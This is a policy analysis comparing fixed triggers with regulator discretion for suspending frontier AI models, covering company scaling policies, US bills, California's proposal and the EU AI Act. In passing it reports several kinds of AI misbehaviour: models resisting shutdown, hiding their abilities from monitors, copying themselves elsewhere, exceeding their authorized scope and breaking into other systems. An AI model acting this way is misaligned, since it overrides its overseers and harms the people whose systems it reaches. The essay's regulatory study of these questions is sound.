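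The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, changed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of September 3, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. By September 23 the definition covered systems that exceed human performance across *most* domains, according to the press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. A model that equals people at many tasks could meet the first definition but not the second, and under a flat ban that difference would decide whether its developer could keep it.

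The same press release claims that AI models can already "automate research to build smarter AI", and in it Casar promised that the bill would immediately halt AI's capacity to develop new AI in place of humans. By the sponsors' account, some existing models may already be close to the threshold.

Even the penalty leaves room for judgment. Sanders and Casar wrote that companies "shall be subject to the corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains that this means forcing a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. But "shall be subject to" usually means that a court may impose a penalty. The sponsors used the same words for prison terms of "not more than 20 years", and a judge would choose the length of those terms.

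The secretary of the new department would adjust the 10^25 threshold every year, and The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison* reports that the secretary would have exclusive authority to do so. Blaze Media's *Bern notice* opposes the bill largely because of how much power it would give officials, and expresses the fear that they would use it politically. Even a bill built around flat prohibitions therefore attracts the usual objection to discretion.

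| Proposal | Fixed in the text | Left to officials |
|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Four prohibited kinds of AI, and a training license above 10^25 operations | Whether to take away a license or order a shutdown, and where to set later thresholds |
| Center for AI Policy | Which systems need a permit | Whether a system is safe enough, and whether to use emergency powers |
| Ayobami | No deployment at Level 3, or further development near Level 4, without adequate safeguards | Whether the safeguards are adequate, and whether an unlisted task is equivalent |
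| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Prohibition of superintelligence, and an immediate pause above 10^25 operations | When the pause ends, where the threshold moves each year, and which models to approve |

### If-then commitments

Companies adopted their own triggers before any legislature enacted one. In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into safety levels based on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic promised to pause training if its models were becoming more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and promised to continue developing a model only if it rated the risk remaining after safeguards "high" or lower, on a scale that went up to "critical". In May 2024 sixteen companies made similar promises at an AI summit in Seoul. ControlAI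 wanted license applicants to present plans that matched those promises.

Holden Karnofsky described the general idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. If a model has a certain dangerous ability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place, and must delay the model if necessary until it does. In one of his examples, the ability is guiding a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. People who disagree about how soon a model will be able to do that can still agree on what a developer should do when one can. A skeptic who expects no model to gain the ability gives up very little by promising to stop if one does.

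These commitments had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its third-level protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. The protections made the model harder to steal and misuse, and Anthropic could put them in place and still release the model.

Anthropic would have sacrificed far more by keeping its promise to stop, and it had already qualified that promise. Ayobami points to a footnote in version 2.1 of the policy that allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached, or came close to, a dangerous ability without adequate protections. He concedes that the footnote made commercial sense, but argues that decisions to abandon safeguards "should never be left to the discretion of competing labs".

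### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on February 24, 2026, and dropped Anthropic's pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The policy relies instead on public roadmaps of safety goals and regular risk reports.

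Anthropic argued that if it stopped while less careful developers continued, those developers would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping alone wouldn't help anyone.

Another reason was that Anthropic's tests could show that a weak model was not dangerous, but a high score didn't clearly show that a model was. Anthropic also thought that a single company might be unable to build the safeguards planned for the highest levels, such as protection against theft by a foreign state. Since the political climate had turned against regulation, the company couldn't expect the government to impose the same limits on its competitors.

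Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, told TIME he worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. In September, Sanders's office made a broader complaint, reported by MeriTalk. The office noted that the major companies had spoken of pausing if their technology became hard to operate safely, but objected that "none of these companies have taken meaningful steps to back up these words". That goes too far, because OpenAI had paused some of its training in August.

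If competitors will continue, a single company has a good reason not to stop. But a promise to stop is only tested in that situation, and Anthropic withdrew its promise because its competitors were willing to continue. It is hard to see how any company could keep a voluntary commitment of this kind under close competition, however sincerely it was made.

### OpenAI reaches its Critical threshold

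OpenAI kept its threshold, and one of its models reached it in 2026. Under the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, a model is at the Critical level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. Models at the level below, High, need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. OpenAI committed to halting further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard.

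On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On August 18, after the Hugging Face breach, it announced a two-week pause in some training of its latest models, and held back its largest planned training run of that kind until August 28. On September 1 it declared that Astra had reached the Critical level, and on September 3 it began releasing the model.

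OpenAI first limited the release to selected organizations and planned to extend it to paying ChatGPT users within days. It reserved Astra's full cyber abilities for a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

Releasing a Critical model did not in itself breach the framework, which calls for stronger safeguards at that level but never a ban. Whether OpenAI should have halted all development in August depends on when it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI made that judgment itself, since under the framework an internal group advises and the company's leadership decides. It stopped only the work that fell short of the new controls, a narrower step than the word "halt" might suggest.

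The date of a suspension would also depend on the burden of proof. A law that suspended work as soon as a developer could not rule out the Critical level would have applied on August 7, 25 days earlier than one that required the developer to confirm it. In both cases OpenAI's own announcement would have set the date, so a government that wanted a reliable trigger would need someone else to make the assessment.

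OpenAI could also have changed the requirement. The framework allows it to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable ones, much as Anthropic's footnote did. In August, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company was planning a revision.

Companies can also stop without a fixed trigger such as a published threshold. Later in September, OpenAI shelved the commercial release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October, Reuters reported. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, and OpenAI appears to have made the decision by judging the results as a whole. One such decision is weak evidence that companies will usually judge well.

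### Triggers that a company cannot rewrite

Casar told reporters that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry". A statute would address much of Anthropic's worry about stopping alone, because its American competitors would have to stop at the same threshold. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* reports that by September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were asking for more government oversight, which suggests that they might accept a limit that also applied to their rivals. The statute would not cover foreign developers, and Casar acknowledged that some in the industry oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement.

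Anthropic's other reasons would apply to a legal trigger as much as to a voluntary one. A statute can't make an ambiguous test result clear or a security problem easier to solve. If Congress had copied Anthropic's 2023 policy into law, regulators in 2026 would have faced the same ambiguous results, and they would have had to decide whether to suspend a license without being able to rewrite the policy first.

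Anthropic could change its policy alone, but Congress would have to pass a new law to change a threshold in a statute. That makes a statutory threshold much harder to weaken when it becomes inconvenient, but also harder to fix. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.25 × 10^25 in three years, far below a threshold of 10^26.

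Bills in Congress differ on who could change the threshold. Biometric Update's *bill before congress would push federal oversight into frontier ai* describes a 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and requires Congress to approve a new definition. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would leave the number to the secretary. A secretary who disliked the law could raise the threshold from 10^25 to 10^27, exempting many models from approval without finding that any of them was safe.

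That power would still be narrower than discretion over each license, because the secretary would have to set one number for the whole industry, in public, and couldn't suspend one developer while sparing another that had used the same computation. But with only a handful of frontier developers, a secretary who knew how much computation each had used could choose a number that exempted one of them.

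If Congress worries mainly that the threshold will be weakened, it could let the secretary lower it alone but require congressional approval for any increase. The department could then keep up with more efficient training methods, while a developer that wanted a looser limit would have to persuade members of Congress to vote for it on the record. But a threshold set too low by mistake would stay there until Congress raised it, and harmless models would need approval in the meantime.

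## The case for leaving suspension to the regulator's judgment

Legislators can set a threshold only for a danger they have foreseen. Supporters of discretion expect some of the worst dangers of frontier AI to be unforeseen, and they doubt that one fixed penalty could suit them all.

### Dangers that nobody listed

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who studies drug regulation, and Carson Ezell argue that the harms from AI involve what economists call Knightian uncertainty, where people don't know the possible outcomes or can't estimate their probabilities. They treat this as a difficulty for anyone who has to approve a model. It is a greater difficulty for legislators writing an automatic trigger, because they have to name the harm years in advance.

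RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should set off an emergency response. An automatic suspension rule would therefore have no agreed trigger to copy, even for a danger that researchers discuss often.

But a regulator also has to recognize an unlisted danger and be willing to act on it. Suppose that 100 serious cases arise and the law's list covers 70 of them. An automatic trigger stops those 70. A regulator who acts in 80 percent of the listed cases and half of the others stops about the same number, 71 (56 plus 15). If the list covers only 50, the trigger stops 50 and the regulator stops 65. Discretion is therefore most useful where lists go out of date quickly.

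### The same score under different safeguards

A test score measures what a model can do, but the danger also depends on the safeguards around it. Suppose one model completes 60 percent of simulated break-ins with its safeguards off, but in normal use the safeguards block 99 percent of malicious requests. Out of 1,000 such requests, about six lead to a successful break-in. A second model completes only 45 percent, but its developer has published the weights, so anyone can remove the safeguards. With them removed, the same 1,000 requests lead to 450 break-ins. A trigger set at 50 percent would suspend the first developer's license but not the second's.

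Legislators could improve the rule by requiring the test to run with the safeguards on, but safeguards can fail suddenly. In June, Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Their discovery did not make the model any more capable. A regulator can ask how easily other people could repeat the method and how soon the developer can repair the weakness, neither of which a test score measures.

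### Partial remedies

Shutting down a model also harms people who had no part in the problem. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) points to the concern that businesses would struggle to keep operating. If the danger comes from a model's ability to run code without supervision, a regulator could have the developer disable that ability, and a hospital could still use the model to summarize records. If one group of customers is misusing the model, the developer could close their accounts.

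These remedies work only if the developer has already built the controls they require. The Commerce Department's June order restricted only foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's models, but Roll Call reports that Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Even a regulator with wide legal discretion may therefore have only one remedy in practice, which is to cut off all users.

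### Warnings first, revocation last

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite set out the best-known theory of graduated sanctions in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They picture enforcement as a pyramid. The regulator begins at the base with persuasion. If that fails, it moves up to a warning letter, then a civil penalty, a criminal penalty, suspension of the license and, at the top, revocation. Most cases should end near the base.

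Companies give way early partly because they know the regulator can ultimately revoke their license. But Ayres and Braithwaite argue that a regulator whose *only* sanction is revocation is weak, because companies know it can't plausibly use so drastic a penalty for most offenses. Having intermediate sanctions makes the threat of revocation believable.

They explain the strategy with a game from the political scientist John Scholz. The company chooses whether to comply or evade, and the regulator chooses whether to be flexible or punitive. In a single round, evasion and punishment are the safer choices, though both sides would do better if they cooperated. If the company and the regulator expect to meet many times, the regulator can cooperate until the company cheats, then punish it, and forgive it once it complies.

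Discretion can also bring the regulator more information. Suppose a developer discovers a flaw in its model that would cost $20 million to repair. If it hides the flaw, it has a 20 percent chance of being caught and losing $500 million, which is an expected loss of $100 million. The developer will report the flaw if it expects the regulator to ask only for a repair, but will hide it if reporting automatically leads to a suspension that costs $300 million.

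A legislature could write this leniency into a rule, for example by sparing any developer from suspension if it reports a flaw within 48 hours. But the rule would also spare a developer that caused the flaw by skipping an obvious test, unless someone had the power to refuse the exemption.

A friendly relationship between regulator and company has risks. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Regulators could come under similar pressure. To counter this, Ayres and Braithwaite would give public interest groups the same information as the regulator, a seat in the negotiations and the power to sue. That would be hard to arrange for frontier AI because much of the information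 would help an attacker.

The middle steps also let a lenient regulator conceal its leniency, as Anesi and Seidmann's model of the compromising jury suggests. And the pyramid works only if the regulator gets a second chance. It suits missed reports and weak security, which a developer can correct after a warning, but a first loss of control could do irreversible damage, so the regulator must be free to start at the top in such a case.

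Ayres and Braithwaite also accepted limits on discretion. They drew a second pyramid for choosing how to regulate a whole industry, with self-regulation at the base. They put detailed commands with *nondiscretionary* punishment at the top, for industries where everything else has failed.

### The power to approve

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a company must run some minimum number of experiments and then obtain a government license that depends at least partly on the results. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates new drugs this way. *Reputation and Power* (2010), Carpenter's history of the agency, traces much of the FDA's influence to its position as gatekeeper. A drug company that will need the agency's approval again has a strong reason to run an extra trial when officials ask for one.

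A regulator with discretion over AI licenses could use it to press a developer for a test that the law doesn't require. Under a purely automatic system, the developer would have to supply only the measurements that the trigger uses.

But Carpenter and Ezell warn that simply copying drug approval would work badly for frontier AI. A pill stays the same after approval, but an AI product is hard to define when its developer keeps modifying the model and other companies build on it. Harm can also spread from one system to another, and several companies may share responsibility for it. They recommend that governments learn from lighter forms of AI regulation and improve the tests. *Certified Safe* (2024) is more favorable to approval regulation, but also lists preparations governments should make before applying it to frontier models.

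### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) would give officials a wide choice of remedies. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the U.S. Congress on July 23, 2026. The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at American cloud prices, if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year.

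If officials applied the revenue test to each model separately, a new model would escape the law until the year after it earned enough to meet the test. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, could prevent this. It would have to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after.

Companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, end users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. CISA would also have to consider, though not necessarily adopt, a requirement that they prepare a graduated set of measures:

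- slowing the model, or limiting users' access or its computing power
- disabling or restricting one of its abilities
- suspending it
- shutting it down
- moving operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version

Companies would prepare these measures for use when there is "evidence of a credible risk" of a serious incident. But the Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order only after finding that such an incident has occurred. A secretary who feared a disaster but could not point to an incident could not order anything. A news article on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026) says the power applies to models that the government decides pose an unacceptable risk, but the bill does not use that phrase.

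Four kinds of incident count, but only if they happen outside structured testing. One is unintended conduct by the model that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. Another is interference with a lawful instruction to shut the model down, and a third is the model hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.

The last is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. This requires no death or damage, so a model that ignored an instruction and deleted a few files might qualify. The bill lists grounds, but one is so broad that the secretary would have to decide which cases are serious.

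Even then the secretary "may" act but need not, and any action must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The company would have to preserve the model's weights, warn users and confirm that it had complied. It could ask the secretary to reconsider, though this would not delay the order, and could challenge the order in a federal appeals court. The bill sets no end date for an order and no condition for lifting it, so the secretary would have as much discretion over the model's return as over its shutdown.

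The maximum penalty is $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an order. When setting the amount, the secretary would consider whether the company had disclosed the violation voluntarily. Minor violations that a company corrects within 30 days would not count. Both provisions fit Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, but the maximum fine is low. A company that earned more than $7.3 billion a year from a model would take in more each day than it could be fined. The government would then have to rely on the Attorney General, who could ask a court to enforce the order.

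The Senate draft's power to block unsafe models would apply earlier, before release. Stan, citing a September Reuters report, adds that companies would have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and could challenge a block in federal court. The senators negotiating the bill had not published a text or settled how much power the government would hold. They also disagreed over who should run the safety tests, and whoever runs them would supply most of the evidence for blocking a model.

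### California's proposal

In November, after consulting emergency officials and four outside experts, California's Government Operations Agency released *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which went further than the House bill. State officials could order a model stopped before a disaster if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. "Compelling" suggests a more demanding test than the House bill's "credible risk", although officials would not have to wait for an incident.

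The developer would be responsible first for containing the danger. The state would step in only in exceptional cases where the developer could not or would not act, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, with a full shutdown as the last resort. The order would take effect immediately and stay in force during a court challenge unless a judge suspended it. Officials would have to lift it once the imminent danger had passed, an end point that the House bill lacks.

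After every order, the California Office of Emergency Services would investigate what happened and update its safety guidance. The report also proposes that companies prepare shutdown procedures with their cloud providers and that independent bodies regularly test whether a model could resist shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. According to Al Bayan, the report concedes that a model already running on outside servers is hard to disable.

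The recommendations extend beyond emergencies. The state would set baseline standards and could limit the use of AI to design its own successors, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). None of this is law yet. The legislature returns on December 7, and Jefferson Public Radio reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on "real shutdown authority". In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin supports the plan and considers a court challenge a bigger threat to it than an act of Congress.

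A bill would have to define "catastrophic". Current state law applies the word to a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or property damage. If the legislature kept that definition, officials would have to predict a disaster that large before acting. Under the House bill, the secretary could respond to a much smaller disaster that had already happened.

### The European Union's power

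The European Commission already has a power of this kind. On August 2, 2026, it gained the authority to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. *Article 93*, published on the official AI Act Service Desk, allows the Commission, "where necessary and appropriate", to request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

The Commission can request measures that reduce a risk only after it has evaluated the model and found "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk". The clause on restricting or recalling a model adds no test of its own. The Act also defines systemic risk broadly. The definition, which SpringLex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* reproduces, includes foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole", if the harm comes from a model's most powerful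 abilities and can spread widely.

A case can begin when a panel of independent scientists sends an alert under *Article 90* (also on the AI Act Service Desk). The Commission's AI Office then normally asks the provider for information. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Before requesting any measure, the office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the case.

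This is close to Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, although the dialogue is optional. Despite the word "request," the Act allows fines for providers that fail to comply.

So far the Commission has used only the lowest steps. The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Some were about safety, and others, sent to more than 30 companies, were about copyright and training data. In October it confirmed that it had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents broke into other organizations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying Euronews, reports that the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

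The European Commission could open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, which cites Bloomberg. A Commission spokesperson said that it had sent only information requests and was assessing the replies. Fines could reach 3 percent of a company's annual sales. The Commission is also building its own secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on developers' reports, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

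The companies and the Commission may first have to argue about whether the Act applies at all. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about its reach, and some think it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official reads it more broadly in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, saying that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the European market. An automatic trigger would not have avoided this dispute, because its drafters would also have had to decide whether unreleased models count.

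### How a standard becomes more precise

The usual objection to discretion is that developers cannot tell what a phrase like "unacceptable risk" prohibits. California's vetoed 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have prohibited releasing models that posed an "unreasonable risk" of catastrophic harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A developer that estimated a one in 100,000 chance of catastrophe could not have known from that wording whether it was allowed to release its model.

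But a regulator can make a vague standard clearer over time. In 1962 Congress required drug companies to use "adequate and well-controlled investigations" to prove that their products worked. In 1970 the FDA issued regulations on what these investigations must include, such as a valid comparison with a control group, and the Supreme Court upheld its approach in 1973. The agency was reviewing thousands of older drugs in those years, so companies soon had many decisions to learn from.

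An AI regulator could similarly narrow a standard by publishing guidance with examples and explaining in each decision which facts mattered most. Developers could then compare their models with earlier cases. The regulator could still change its policy, but the Supreme Court held in *FCC v. Fox* (2009) that American agencies must acknowledge such a change and give good reasons for it.

This has begun in Europe on a small scale. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* finds that these requests already show what the office expects of providers. California's investigations after each order would serve the same purpose. The AI Kill Switch Act does less, because it requires the secretary to report each order to Congress but not to publish the reasons.

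Frontier AI regulation has far fewer cases than drug regulation. Suppose a standard leaves 20 equally common questions open, and each published decision settles one of them at random. After *n* decisions, the expected share of settled questions is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. If the regulator suspends one license every two years, it makes five decisions in a decade and settles about 23 percent of the questions on average. By then, changes in the technology may have made some of the answers useless.

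The regulator could speed this up by also publishing its reasons when it decides not to act. If it reviewed five releases a year from each of five developers, it would make 25 decisions and settle about 72 percent of the questions in the first year. It could leave out details that would help an attacker or a competitor.

Negotiation slows the process down. It also means the Commission can accept a provider's promises and close a case without deciding whether the original conduct broke the law, and no court reviews the question. The flexibility that persuades one developer to cooperate can therefore leave others unsure what the law allows, unless the regulator publishes the terms of the settlement and explains why it accepted them.

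## The case for triggers that force a decision

Supporters of a middle position want the law to require the government to respond to certain events but let officials choose the response. If an outside body reported that a model had escaped its developer's control, for example, the regulator would have to act, but it could choose between cutting the model off from the internet and shutting it down.

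Legislators can't know the right remedy for an escape before it happens, but they can be fairly sure that someone should investigate it. A duty to investigate also removes the easiest way for an official to avoid blame, which is to never open a file. Without a file, the official doesn't have to sign anything and may never have to explain why there isn't one.

### Four ways to force a decision

Suppose the trigger is a confirmed report that a model broke out of its test environment and reached an outside network. A legislature could attach four different consequences to it.

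Under a review trigger, the regulator might have fourteen days to issue a written decision, and would have to give its reasons even if it decided to do nothing.

With a presumptive trigger, the regulator would have to suspend the license after fourteen days unless the developer showed that the model was safe. How much this shift in the burden of proof matters depends on the standard of proof. If each side only has to show that it is more likely right than wrong, the burden decides the case only when the evidence is evenly balanced. But suppose the law requires 75 percent confidence and the evidence suggests a 40 percent chance that the model is dangerous. The regulator could not suspend the license if it bore the burden, but the developer would lose the license if it had to prove safety, because it could show only a 60 percent chance that the model was safe. For any chance of danger between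 25 and 75 percent, the burden of proof decides the result. The developer also holds most of the evidence, and bearing the burden gives it a reason to produce that evidence.

A minimum response sets the least the regulator must do and lets it do more. After an escape, for example, the regulator might have to cut the model off from outside networks for thirty days, and could also suspend the license. The delegation model supports setting a minimum when the regulator is lenient, and US banking law sets minimum responses for when banks run short of capital. The minimum has to suit the mildest case the trigger covers, so a broad trigger can require only a mild response.

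The last form is automatic suspension with restart by permission. The developer must stop immediately and can't resume until the regulator agrees, so officials deliberate while the model is off. But users bear the cost of a false alarm for as long as that takes. If a suspension costs them $10 million a day, a false alarm that takes the regulator sixty days to clear costs them $600 million.

| Form | What the event requires | What officials decide | If officials never decide |
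|---|---|---|---|
| Review trigger | A written decision by a deadline | Whether to act, and how | The model keeps running, unless the law provides otherwise |
| Presumptive trigger | Suspension, unless the developer rebuts the case for it | Whether the rebuttal succeeds | The suspension takes effect |
| Minimum response | A fixed restriction | Whether to add to it | Only the minimum applies |
| Automatic suspension with restart by permission | Immediate suspension | When the model returns, and on what conditions | The model stays off |

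If the regulator is slow or understaffed, the last column may matter most. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, would give the government 30 days, and possibly 30 more, to review a powerful model before release. The developer would generally have to follow the National Security Agency's recommendations, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A shortage of reviewers would therefore let models through, whereas under the pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, models would stay off the market if the department had no staff.

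### The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour referral

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, contains half of a review trigger. Each of the largest developers would have to retain an independent verification organization (IVO) to assess its safety measures continuously. If an IVO concluded that a model fell short of the bill's safety standard in a way that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, "for consideration of an emergency order". The 72 hours begin when the IVO reaches its conclusion, so this deadline doesn't limit how long it can deliberate.

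The bill doesn't require the Secretary to respond to a referral and sets no deadline for doing so. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office calls the referral mandatory, but that describes only the IVO's duty to make it. The Secretary would have to notify Congress of every emergency order within three days and publish each final order, but a Secretary who did nothing after a referral would have no order to report or publish. Even if state attorneys general opted in to receive referrals, the bill would give them no power to stop the model.

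The bill's definitions also leave a lot to judgment. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It defines "imminent" as "present or impending". People usually call a disaster imminent when it is about to happen, but a *risk* can be present today even if the disaster is years away. One Secretary could therefore apply the clause to almost any dangerous model, while another could wait until an attack was under way.

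The safety standard also requires the IVO to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An IVO that considered a model dangerous but beneficial on balance would not have to refer it, although the Secretary could still suspend it.

Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years would need an IVO, but emergency orders could apply to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. A well-funded startup with few customers could train such a model without an IVO to warn of danger. The startup would have to report a serious incident to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours, but nobody would have to consider an emergency order in response. The Under Secretary could raise these thresholds but not lower them, so only Congress could lower them if more efficient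 training made it possible to build dangerous models below them.

### How long an order lasts

The bill puts far more pressure on a Secretary who has stopped a model than on one who hasn't. The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk and lasts up to 45 days. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide the matter within 30 days of the request.

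At that hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill doesn't define the phrase, but federal contracting rules use it as the standard for suspending a contractor, where it means enough information to support a reasonable belief. If courts borrowed that meaning, the Secretary could win with fairly thin evidence.

The Secretary must support a final order with a written finding that gives facts and reasons, and can issue the order only while a provisional order is still in effect. The timing could be tight. If the developer requests a hearing on the tenth day, the decision may come on day 40, leaving five days for the final order. If it requests one on the first day, the decision is due by day 31 and the provisional order lapses a week later.

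Under the bill, a Secretary who missed this deadline could not issue a second provisional order based on the same facts. No other federal official, including the President, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The government would therefore lose its power to stop the model for those reasons. This part of the bill does force a decision, because the model would run if nobody made one.

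A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding based on the facts at that time. Keeping a model off for a full year would require a provisional order, a final order and three renewals, so the Secretary would have to justify the suspension in writing four times after the provisional stage. The Secretary would keep wide discretion over the remedy. An order could cover all of a developer's work on the model or only certain users or uses, or it could apply only while specified safeguards were missing.

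Each order would have to state the criteria for lifting it. The Secretary must lift the order once the developer meets those criteria, or once the activity would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk, and must answer a request to lift it within 14 days. This is a clear improvement on the AI Kill Switch Act, which has no condition for lifting an order. But the Secretary would have to choose the criteria carefully, because if the developer met them and officials had meanwhile discovered a different danger, the Secretary would still have to lift the order and start again with a new provisional one.

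Representative Lori Trahan, one of the two main sponsors, is now revising the bill. On November 19 she released a summary of the new version, which would preserve stronger state laws, but she had not released the full text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the new version would expand incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Representative Jay Obernolte, her Republican co-author, had not signed on. None of the reported changes would require the Secretary to answer a referral.

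### Stricter treatment for the auditors

The U.S. House of Representatives bill treats the auditors more harshly than the developers. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's license after finding any of the following:

- its plan for assessing developers is materially misleading or inaccurate
- it departs from the plan in a way that materially impairs its work
- a material change compromises its independence from the AI industry
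- technology has made its methods obsolete
- a model it verified fails to meet the safety standard
- it has failed to comply with its obligations under the bill's verification rules

Although the penalty is mandatory, most of these grounds are standards, so an official who wanted to spare an IVO could decline to find, for example, that its methods were obsolete. The last ground leaves too little discretion because it has no qualifier such as "materially". Read literally, it would strip an IVO of its license for filing one report a day late.

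The ground about failed models is a presumptive trigger. The IVO can keep its license by proving that it identified the weakness and recommended adequate corrections, and that the model failed because the developer didn't make them. An IVO that approved a model in March and discovered a serious flaw in June might be unable to prove this, because its assessment had missed the flaw. If it reported the flaw, it would supply the evidence against its own license. Congress could remove this conflict by protecting an IVO that promptly corrects its mistake.

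Mandatory revocation is easier to carry out against an auditor than against a developer, because no hospital or bank stops working when an auditor closes. It becomes harder if there are very few IVOs. Revoking the license of the only one with experts in biological weapons would leave developers without anyone to assess that risk, so an official might well avoid making the finding that requires revocation.

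### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has proposed a power that would be harder for the government to use. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the draft bill, which Anthropic shared privately with members of Congress. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department. The department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model because it could not issue an order itself. No other federal agency could suspend the model.

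The department could ask for this only if it could foresee a disaster in the near future that would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage. These figures are close to the FRONTIER Act's. The draft covers only risks from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, while the FRONTIER Act also includes chemical and nuclear weapons.

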